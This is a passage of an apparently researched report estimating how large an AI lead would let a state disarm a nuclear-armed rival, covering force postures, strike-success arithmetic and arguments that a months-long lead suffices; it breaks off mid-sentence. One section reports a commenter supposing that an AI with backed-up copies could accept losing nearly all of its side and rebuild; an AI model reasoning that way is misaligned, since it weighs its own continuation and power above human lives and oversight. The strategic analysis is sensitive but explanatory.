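# How large an AI lead would a state need to disarm a nuclear rival that also has advanced AI?

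## What would disarming a nuclear rival require, and what counts as an AI lead?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. That threat depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. While two rivals both have this capability, neither can strike first without risking its own destruction. A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, aims to remove that capability and leave the victim unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

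Some arguments for racing to advanced AI assume that the leading country could carry out such a strike, or credibly threaten one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and research organisation, the policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues over which Russian leaders would risk nuclear war. A state with much better AI would face the same limit unless AI broke deterrence.

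Call the state with the more capable AI, which might strike first, the leader, and the nuclear-armed state behind it the laggard.

### The forces that would have to be removed

Nuclear powers keep their long-range weapons in silos, in submarines, on trucks and at bomber bases.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Crews can fire the missile at short notice, even in peacetime. But a silo cannot move, and anyone with satellite photographs can find it. According to pimpale's Substack essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret 1983 US government study indicated that the accurate new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Many missiles carry several warheads that fly to separate targets, so a single attacking missile can threaten up to ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda note in *World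 nuclear forces* (2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Leaders who fear losing their silos this way may plan to launch on warning, firing after they detect an attack but before it lands.

Analysts generally regard missile submarines as the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. These nuclear-powered boats carry long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so a searcher mostly has to listen for them against the noise of the ocean. They are expensive to run, and most navies keep only a fraction of them on patrol in peacetime.

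A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. It survives by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Russia and China rely heavily on these trucks. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways.

Bombers can take off quickly and, unlike missiles, can be recalled after launch, but they are vulnerable on the ground. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

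States keep several kinds of nuclear forces because each has different weaknesses. A breakthrough in listening for submarines doesn't help an attacker destroy a missile truck in a tunnel, and a missile accurate enough to destroy a silo is useless against a submarine the attacker can't locate. An attacker therefore has to solve several unrelated problems and have all the solutions ready on the same day. Britain, however, relies on submarines alone, and SIPRI estimates that the one it has at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads.

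The table shows the forces of the three largest nuclear powers as of January 2026. The counts come from Kristensen and Korda, and the split of Russia's ICBMs between silos and trucks comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
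| ICBM launchers in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

All of these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to make. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their long-range forces to each other, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The figures for China are the least certain. Of China's 343 silo launchers, 320 are in three new fields, and the US Defense Department judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. There is no public evidence that those missiles carry warheads.

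The table has no separate rows for two groups of weapons. Russia's stockpile includes about 1,794 warheads for shorter-range systems, all probably in storage. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a truck-borne missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of these launchers have a nuclear role. An attacker who could not tell which ones would have to track all 300, in addition to the 132 launchers that carry ICBMs.

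The submarine rows don't show how many warheads each boat carries. SIPRI's figures imply roughly 80 to 100 warheads on a fully loaded American boat (20 missiles with four or five warheads each), about 64 on a Russian one and 12 on a Chinese one. At any time about two American and two Russian boats are in long overhauls and carry no missiles.

### Peacetime and crisis

The number of these weapons an attacker would have to find varies from day to day. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China, by contrast, has traditionally kept its warheads away from its missiles. Most of the warheads are in a central complex near the city of Baoji and in smaller regional depots.

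That practice is loosening, though outsiders disagree about how far. US officials have suggested in private that Chinese submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report this in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, but find no confirmation. They consider Xi Jinping unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times, given his purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. The estimate of 34 warheads with operational forces rests partly on the US officials' private remarks, so the true number on an ordinary day could be close to zero or well above 34.

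Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime and send them out when tension rises, according to pimpale. Consistent with this, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, its newest mobile ICBM in regular service, by counting garages at known bases. A launcher in a known garage is as fixed a target as a silo and much less protected.

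This is why pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. The attacker already knows the locations of the silos, missile-truck garages, airfields and submarines in port. It still has to find a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before anyone can order a launch. In a crisis, the laggard sends its missile trucks onto the roads, puts more submarines to sea and readies its bombers. China would presumably also move warheads out of storage. The attacker's search then becomes many times larger, and the crews it is looking for expect to be hunted.

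A leader planning a surprise attack would need AI mainly for speed and secrecy, because it must build and position its weapons without alarming the laggard, whereas in a crisis it would need AI mainly to find moving targets. The crisis case deserves at least as much attention, because a government is more likely to contemplate a nuclear strike when relations have already collapsed, and by then the trucks may have left their garages. Garrisoning is also only a habit, and a laggard that came to fear a surprise attack could keep more of its trucks on the road all year, though this would add wear and raise the risk of accidents.

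Launch on warning further complicates a surprise strike. China has at least three early-warning satellites, and the US Defense Department believes they can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. By pimpale's figures, missiles from a submarine close offshore could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need fifteen or more to assess the warning and order a counterstrike. If those numbers are right, the silos would be lost before the order came. But they are rough, and a state can shorten its response time by deciding in advance who may give the order and on what evidence.

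### Three disarming routes

Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House and took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, says a state can remove a rival's second strike in three ways. It can destroy the rival's weapons, disable its command network or intercept what it launches.

To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, a state must know where every submarine and mobile launcher is at the same moment, and have a weapon close enough to hit each one before it moves or fires. Finding one submarine on Monday and another on Thursday helps only if the state can still track the first on Thursday. It already knows where the silos and airfields are, but it must strike them at the same time as everything else, because the first explosion would alert the rival to the attack.

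The command network consists of the sensors, command posts and communications through which a state's leaders detect an attack and order retaliation. If it fails, the missiles may survive without anyone being able to fire them. To disarm a rival by attacking only this network, the state with the AI lead would have to cut every path by which a valid order could travel, including backups it may not know about, and keep them all cut. The rival's submarines and trucks would still have their missiles, and one restored radio link could make them usable again.

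Interception means trying to stop the missiles in flight, rather than attacking the network or the weapons before launch. The leader does not need to know where the weapons are hidden, as it would to attack them directly. But it needs enough defences in place beforehand, and they have to work the first time against an attack whose timing and direction the laggard chooses.

None of the three has to succeed completely if the leader can combine them. If the leader disrupts the command network for an hour, it has an hour to look for the launchers that its opening salvo missed. Destroying more launchers leaves fewer missiles to intercept, and a defence that 200 missiles would overwhelm might cope with ten. pimpale's case for a feasible strike depends on such a combination, in which cyberattacks and strikes on the rival's leadership slow the order to retaliate while missiles destroy the silos,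 and interceptors deal with the missiles that are left.

A little arithmetic shows the attraction. Let *N* be the number of warheads the laggard starts with, *d* the share that the opening attack destroys, *h* the share of the remainder that the leader finds and destroys during the delay, and *m* the share of launched warheads that the defence stops. The number that get through is

*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*).

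If a rival has 200 warheads and, purely for illustration, *d* is 90 per cent, *h* is 50 per cent and *m* is 80 per cent, the opening attack leaves 20 warheads, the hunt leaves 10, and 2 arrive. The defence alone would have let 40 through.

The formula makes the attacker's prospects look better than they are in two ways. First, multiplying the shares together assumes that the three efforts fail independently, but a single event can undermine all of them. If the laggard gets a day's warning, its trucks disperse (*d* falls), its commanders may authorise crews to fire without further orders (*h* falls towards zero), and the attacker's missile defence faces a much larger salvo than it was designed for. Second, an average hides how unevenly warheads would arrive. An average of two can mean that none arrive in most cases, but that occasionally a Russian submarine launches all 64 of its warheads.

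### Four measures of an AI lead

People who say one country is "ahead in AI" may mean different things. The most common measure is calendar time, or how many months the lagging country's AI will take to reach the leader's current level. This report uses "AI lead" in that sense unless otherwise stated. A lead measured in time can be compared with other durations, such as the years it takes to build a satellite constellation or a class of submarine.

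How large a gap in ability a lead of some months represents depends on how fast AI is improving and what it is used for. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine AI that speeds up progress in undersea sensing by a factor of ten, so that a century's worth of advances arrives in a decade. A state six months behind would then be missing what would have been five years of research without AI. They also distinguish a world in which capability rises gently with investment from one in which it jumps at certain thresholds. A six-month gap may hardly matter on the battlefield in the first world, but in the second it may mean that one state can do something the other cannot do at all. The quality of the best model therefore has to be measured separately, both as relative capability (how much better one state's AI is than the other's) and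 as absolute capability (what that AI can do at all). A large relative advantage is worth little if the task is beyond both models or easy for both.

A state can also lead by having more computing power to run its models. If two states have equally capable models but one can run ten times as many copies, that state can read ten times as much sensor data or pursue ten times as many weapon designs. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this capacity with National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. They consider it an open question whether ten times the computing power would produce decisively faster scientific discovery.

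The remaining measure is how far the armed forces have put AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI team that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well institutions absorb it and much less on the technology. A fleet may lack the data links, security clearances or trained officers needed to use a model that any civilian can open on a phone. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring part of this problem by tracking the time between a government's decision to turn computing power to national purposes and when that capacity comes online, which they call Compute Mobilization Latency.

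A state can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Suppose one country has the best model by eight months and far more chips than its rival, but those chips serve private customers in commercial data centres, and the country's navy is still testing a model from two years ago. The rival's best model is weaker, but it already runs on its navy's own computers and sorts the signals from its underwater microphones every night. The first country leads on calendar time, model quality and total computing power, but if a crisis broke out this week, the rival would have the better AI in military use. With a year to prepare, the first country might well overtake it.

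### The question in exact terms

This report tries to estimate the smallest AI lead that would make a disarming strike usable against a nuclear-armed rival with near-frontier AI. Near-frontier means within about a year of the most capable systems in existence.

To be usable, and not just possible in principle, a disarming capability must have its sensors, weapons and software in the field and working together. The leader's government must trust them enough to risk its cities on the result, and the laggard must not yet have adapted. A brilliant design for a submarine detector is not enough if the laggard changes how its submarines operate before the detectors are deployed.

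It matters just as much that the rival also has advanced AI. Most of the difficulty comes from the rival's ability to use its AI to hide launchers, feed false data to the leader's sensors, harden its networks and improve its defences. The United States and China fit this description best, whichever of them leads. Russia is a less clear case as an American target. Its arsenal is far larger than China's but, as pimpale observes, it has no significant AI industry of its own. It would rely on models that others publish or sell, so how close it gets to the frontier depends on how far those models trail the best ones and how much computing power it can find to run them.

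## How close to perfect would the strike have to be?

How large an AI lead a state needs depends on how many of its rival's weapons it must destroy. A government that must destroy all of them has to be better at almost everything than one willing to lose a few cities.

### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Suppose the laggard has *n* weapons, and the leader destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.99, the leader has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 weapons and a 5 per cent chance of destroying all of 300. For a 95 per cent chance against 300 weapons, *p* has to be about 0.9998, which allows roughly one failure in 5,800 attempts. Three hundred is a realistic number, since China has slightly more ICBM silos than that.

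Real weapons fall well short of that. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles would now destroy a Russian silo about 96 per cent of the time, up from 79 per cent in 1985. At that rate, an attack on 300 silos would leave 12 standing on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 200,000.

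Firing more warheads at each silo improves the odds. Planners used to stop at two, because one explosion can wreck the warheads arriving behind it, but Press argues that better accuracy now permits three or more. If two warheads destroy a silo 96 per cent of the time, one does so about 80 per cent of the time. Three per silo would then give a 9 per cent chance of destroying all 300 silos. Raising that chance above 95 per cent would take six per silo, or 1,800 warheads, slightly more than the United States has on missiles and at bomber bases today. The 96 per cent figure leaves out newer fuzes, which would reduce the number needed somewhat.

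Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated that when China had about 20 missiles in silos, an American first strike had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, which implies a success rate of roughly 97 to 99.7 per cent per silo. At the same rates, the chance of destroying all of 300 silos would be between about one in 8,000 and 46 per cent. China could reduce the odds this much by building more silos and putting missiles in them, even if satellites could see every silo.

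### Errors that every weapon shares

The calculation so far assumes that failures are independent, but many have a common cause. The physicist Kosta Tsipis and the nuclear policy analyst Matthew Bunn made this point about missile accuracy in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Scientific American, 1983). They compared 2,000 warheads with random aiming errors to 2,000 rolls of a die, where the average result is predictable. But if the attacker's map places a whole missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at that field will land 20 metres off, and the errors won't average out.

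A 20-metre error would not have mattered against the silos of 1983, which a half-megaton warhead could destroy from 300 metres away, but other shared errors would have. Bunn and Tsipis considered a Soviet attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 American silos, which on standard assumptions would have destroyed 72 per cent of them. The share fell to 45 per cent when they assumed that the missiles were 10 per cent less accurate and less reliable than in tests, the explosions were somewhat weaker, the silos were somewhat harder, and the first wave's debris damaged the second. Missiles have become far more accurate since, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasoning still holds because a mistake about how a missile performs in war applies to every missile of that type.

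A simple extension of the formula shows the effect. Let *c* be the chance of a shared error serious enough to spare at least one weapon. The chance of complete success becomes

(1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

If *c* is 5 per cent, the leader cannot do better than 95 per cent however many warheads it fires, because extra warheads raise *p* but do not change *c*.

An AI targeting system is a likely source of shared errors. If one model sorts all the images and signals, and it recognises missile trucks by a feature that the laggard has quietly changed, it will miss every truck with the new feature. Checking the results with more copies of that model would add little, since they would all make the same error. Separate systems built from different data would work better, but they would still reflect the leader's intelligence mistakes about the laggard, including any the laggard had caused with decoys.

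Shared errors can raise the odds of a perfect strike. If 300 weapons each have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed and their fates are independent, the leader has a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all and should expect about three to survive. If their fates are completely tied together, the chance of destroying them all rises to 99 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 300 survive.

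### When would a strike be worth the risk?

How high the chance of success must be depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, includes a short model of a nuclear first strike for comparison. Let *V* be the gain if the strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of carrying it out. If *s* is the probability of success, the strike breaks even when

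*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* = 0.

The model assigns a value of about zero to waiting, because a state that does not attack keeps the peace it already has. Tan solves the equation for *V*. Solving it for *s* instead gives a rule: strike only if the probability of success exceeds

(*D* + *I*) / (*V* + *D*).

With *I* set to zero for now, if retaliation would do 20 times as much harm as success would do good, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. If it would do 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 100/101, or 99.0 per cent. Reaching 99.0 per cent against 300 weapons, with independent failures, requires a success rate of about 99.997 per cent per weapon, or one failure in 30,000. At that threshold, a shared error with a probability above 1 per cent rules out the strike, however good the weapons are.

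Nobody can measure *V* and *D* for a nuclear war, so the formula can't be used to decide what a real government should do. It is more useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the value of waiting matters a great deal. Suppose a leader in a crisis believes there is an even chance that the laggard is about to attack anyway and do the same damage *D*. The expected loss from waiting is then half of *D*. With *D* at 100 times *V*, the required probability of success drops from 99 per cent to just under 50. Glaser and Fetter describe the choice at that point as one between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a second strike. A frightened government might therefore accept odds it would reject in peacetime, and its fear might be mistaken. The laggard's trucks and submarines would probably have dispersed by then, making success less likely.

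The term *I* can also determine whether a strike is worthwhile. It includes the political and moral consequences of killing large numbers of people in a surprise attack, which the leader faces even if no missile comes back. Once *I* is as large as *V*, the threshold reaches 100 per cent and no strike is worthwhile.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. This suggests that a state can have strong reasons not to attack even when its rival has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate such an attack, and that they didn't want another war or the role of aggressor. The case is weaker evidence than people sometimes claim, because the early American stockpile was small and the Soviet army could have responded in Europe.

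### Two cities or twenty

Tan's model has only two outcomes, success and disaster. Two schools of strategists have long argued over whether that is a fair picture of nuclear war.

According to Winter-Levy, most academics belong to the assured destruction school, which holds that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any decision that led to one hydrogen bomb hitting one of a country's own cities would be "a catastrophic blunder".

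The official American standard of the 1960s was very different. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, which planners thought would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter explain that the figure marked roughly where additional warheads stopped adding much damage. It was not an estimate of how much loss would deter Soviet leaders, and a far smaller threat might have been enough.

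Advocates of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, and that a government has a duty to reduce the number if it can. Damage limitation has long been American policy. One contributor to a roundtable by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes recent historical work showing that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and tried for decades to escape it. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that accurate weapons, better sensors and smaller arsenals have made escape more realistic, so that one side in a nuclear exchange might suffer far less than the other. They concede that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given time and motivation.

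Glaser and Fetter tried to define a meaningful reduction in damage. Their range runs from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities up to 40 equivalent megatons, enough to kill about a fifth of the US population. Even at the low end, ten 200-kiloton warheads on the ten largest American cities would end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output. Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should stop pursuing damage limitation against China, because Chinese mobile missiles could defeat it and the benefits were small. Green and Long replied that damage limitation was vital to American strategy and far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter had judged, even in a long arms race.

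Part of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. A leader at peace is choosing whether to attack at all, and the prospect of losing a single city is usually enough to deter them. A leader who thinks nuclear war is coming regardless is choosing between a worse war and a less terrible one, so losing two cities instead of twenty makes an enormous difference. An American defence secretary blurred the two decisions in the 1960s by suggesting that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defences cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million, and it is hard to think of anything.

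How close to perfect the strike must be depends heavily on which of the two standards the attacker has to meet. The table assumes 300 weapons, independent failures and an attacker that wants to be 95 per cent sure of meeting the standard.

| Weapons the leader is willing to let survive | Success rate needed against each weapon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 95.3% |

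A leading state that can tolerate ten survivors can fail about 120 times as often as one that can tolerate none. Press gives two warheads a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, which already meets the standard in the bottom row of the table. The United States would therefore need no AI lead to keep survivors below about 20 if it had to destroy only silos and the missiles were still in them when the warheads arrived.

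Submarines undermine this result for the damage limiter, because missing a single fully loaded boat, even a Chinese one, could break a limit of ten. Relaxing the standard helps a great deal against silos, somewhat against trucks and hardly at all against submarines, unless missile defences can intercept what the submarines fire.

If the assured-destruction school is right, the leader needs a lead long enough to solve every part of the problem almost perfectly and then be confident that it has. Possibly no lead over a competent rival would be long enough. On the damage-limitation view, a shorter lead is worth having because each improvement in finding trucks or stopping missiles could save a city. The shorter lead would make a war less destructive and perhaps make threats more credible, but it wouldn't make it sensible to attack a rival that is not about to attack. Arguments for racing usually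 depend on such an attack being sensible.

### Why confidence would be scarce

Even if a strike would work, the leading state might not be able to know that in advance. Winter-Levy emphasises that nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target. A navy cannot practise sinking all of a rival's submarines at once. A cyber unit cannot safely test its malware on the rival's command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. The unit has to practise on a model of the network instead, and the model's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a closely guarded system.

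Even ordinary weapons tests provide much less evidence than these success rates require. By a statistical rule of thumb, *N* trials without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. To show that a system fails less than once in 5,800 attempts, a military would need more than 17,000 flawless trials. Bunn and Tsipis reported that the United States typically flew a new ICBM 25 to 30 times early in its deployment, and then five to ten times a year. The test warheads came down in a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. No one had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion. AI could run millions of simulated attacks, but if they all used the same wrong estimate of how hard the silos are, running more of them would not correct the error.

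The leader's knowledge of its own forces also has gaps. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines the testing rules of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The command estimates the probability that crews will receive and carry out a launch order, but does not combine that estimate with the reliability of the weapons, so the overall probability that an order would produce the intended result is unknown.

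The leader could rehearse parts of the operation. It could hunt its own submarines, for example, or predict for months where the laggard's boats were and check the predictions whenever a boat returned to port. A long run of correct predictions would be evidence that the tracking worked, but only for the boats and trucks the system had found. A launcher the AI had never noticed would not show up in the record as a mistake, and outsiders do not know exactly how many launchers China or Russia has.

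This makes a claim to have found every weapon much harder to check than a claim to have found one. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Would the president believe it firmly enough to launch? Certainty about the locations would also require certainty that no countermeasure had worked against the system. Leaders may trust AI more as they gain experience with it, and a system that had been right about many other intelligence questions would deserve consideration. But that record would come from questions whose answers somebody could check.

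*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that a large AI lead could make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Its author expects AI to advance military technology by years or even centuries, but still thinks China, with its own AI industry, could probably keep the United States "unacceptably uncertain" of success.

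### Leaders who would accept worse odds

All of this assumes that the side with the AI lead cares a great deal about what retaliation would destroy. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objected that an AI might not. With copies stored in many places, it could lose 99 per cent of its side, restore itself from backups and rebuild, if the enemy was gone. The essay's author agreed that actors that are easy to rebuild, or willing to take large risks, need a much smaller lead before a strike looks attractive. The author expects a democratic United States to demand near-certainty and an authoritarian government to have fewer qualms. pimpale likewise suggests that authoritarian governments, and states already at war, may be more willing to absorb losses.

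These actors have a smaller *D* in the formula. If they would lose as much from retaliation as they would gain from success, the threshold is 50 per cent. If they would lose only a tenth as much as they would gain, the threshold is 9 per cent, and a fairly crude capability might be enough.

*D* may not fall far. Stored copies of an AI can survive a nuclear war, but to run again they need electricity, data centres and chip factories, which are large, fixed and mostly unprotected targets. An authoritarian ruler may care less than an elected one about civilian deaths but still care very much about the capital, the army and the loyalty of the people who keep the regime in power, all of which a nuclear attack could destroy.

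The essay also describes a danger that would develop more slowly. Once machines do most of the work in factories and armies, a government has less practical need of its population, and if its leaders are safe themselves, it can more easily trade the population's security for advantage. The essay is less concerned with such leaders deliberately starting a nuclear war than with their pushing harder in disputes over territory or resources, which could lead to one by accident.

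## Why do some argue that a lead of months would be enough?

Some people think an AI lead of six months could be enough, even though disarming a nuclear rival leaves almost no room for failure. They expect AI to speed up research, including weapons research, until six months of it produces what used to take decades. They don't claim that a model six months better than its rival would find every Russian submarine.

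Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024, especially in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's forecasts, rates his predictions about computing and energy more highly than those about politics.

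### The steps of the argument

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the job of a human AI researcher, a laboratory can run millions of copies, perhaps at 10 to 100 times human speed, to design better AI. He expects them to make a decade's progress in under a year. He grants that 100,000 times the labour would not bring 100,000 times the progress, because the copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. But he would be surprised if it did not bring ten times the progress.

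In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American company has 300,000 copies of its best model doing research by September 2027. The copies speed up progress in AI methods about 50-fold, and would speed it up more if they had more chips.

Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI which improves AI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of even months could bring an overwhelming military advantage, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of his essay *Situational Awareness*. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack.

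The argument then moves from AI research to weapons research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to fit 100 years of discoveries into a decade. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, likewise wrote in 2025 that if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that passage and cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

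The argument also requires that this research make nuclear forces vulnerable. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on Aschenbrenner's essay, he suggests that advanced sensor networks and swarms of autonomous drones could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that AI might find every mobile launcher or make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also produce a missile defence that stops all retaliation, or deceptions so elaborate that the victim does not understand what is happening. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish weapons that would let a state dominate its rivals in everything short of nuclear war from those that would overturn the nuclear balance and give one state a "strategic monopoly".

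These writers disagree about what a government should do. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against a bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to foresee the danger and sabotage the leading project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. They list possible weapons but do not estimate how long a lead each would take. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that the weapons would work at all. He argues that rivals could thwart the weapons with countermeasures, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

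A reader can therefore accept that AI will transform research and still reject the conclusion about nuclear weapons. The reader can also test the argument on its own terms by asking how much research a lead of months would make possible.

### Converting months into years of research

Suppose AI makes research *k* times faster than people could manage alone, and the laggard will have equally good AI *L* years later. During those *L* years the leader completes

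*k* × *L*

years of ordinary research, meaning research at the pace people kept before AI. In the undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues, six months at tenfold speed was worth five years.

This is roughly the most the lead could be worth. Even a laggard with no useful AI does some research in the meantime, so the gap is closer to (*k* − 1) × *L*, or four and a half years in the example. If the speed-up is still rising, *k* should be the leader's average speed-up over the last *L* years, not its current peak. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead worked at the ordinary pace for the first three months and at tenfold speed for the last three. It has done 2.75 years of research in that half-year, not five.

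The formula also treats research as one activity, although AI will speed up some kinds much more than others. A 50-fold speed-up in AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, would not mean a 50-fold speed-up in submarine detection, where researchers have to put sensors in the sea and wait for a submarine to pass. The formula's result is in years of research, so it leaves out the time needed to build and deploy what the research produces.

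The table shows the upper limit for several leads and speed-ups. The last column gives the speed-up needed to match a technological gap of 20 to 30 years.

| AI lead | Worth at twofold speed | At tenfold speed | At 50-fold speed | Speed-up needed for 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 80 to 120 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years | 40 to 60 |
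| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years | 20 to 30 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years | 10 to 15 |

These figures are on top of any advantage the leader already has. If its navy were 10 years ahead in underwater listening, five more years of research would put it 15 years ahead.

### What the Gulf War shows

The range of 20 to 30 years comes from Aschenbrenner's main historical example, the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The two sides had similar numbers, and he attributes the lopsided result to a technological lead of that size, according to *AGI as National Security*.

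A state with a six-month AI lead would need research to run 40 to 60 times faster than normal to open a gap that size. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* falls in that range, but it applies to research on AI methods, not weapons. Aschenbrenner, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, forecasts a century's progress in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. At that speed the leader would have to be two to three years ahead, so the most common forecast about research does not support the claim that months would be enough, at least by the standard of the Gulf War.

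The standard is too low, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could miss many targets and still win. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's own survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Iraq went on firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, which made little difference to the outcome because the missiles carried conventional warheads. The coalition also had more than five months to move its forces into place while Iraq waited. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors, but this comparison has the same weakness, since the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities.

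How much a gap in years matters also depends on which problem the research is meant to solve. Missile submarines are still the hardest nuclear forces to destroy, 35 years after the Gulf War. Submarine designers kept working during that time too, so a detector from 2026 might do well against a submarine from 1991. A leader with a large enough *k* × *L* would have that kind of one-sided progress for a while. But the example suggests that 20 or 30 years of research can transform tank battles without transforming the search for submarines.

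### How a lead widens

Faster progress widens the gap in ability even when the lead in calendar time stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every month, the same 4.4-month lead would let closed models handle tasks 21 times as long as open-weight models can.

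The calendar lead itself grows only if the laggard takes longer than the leader to make the same progress, and a shortage of chips is the most likely reason. Ord describes a model that Tom Davidson of Forethought and colleagues published in 2026, in which AI does the research that makes AI more efficient:

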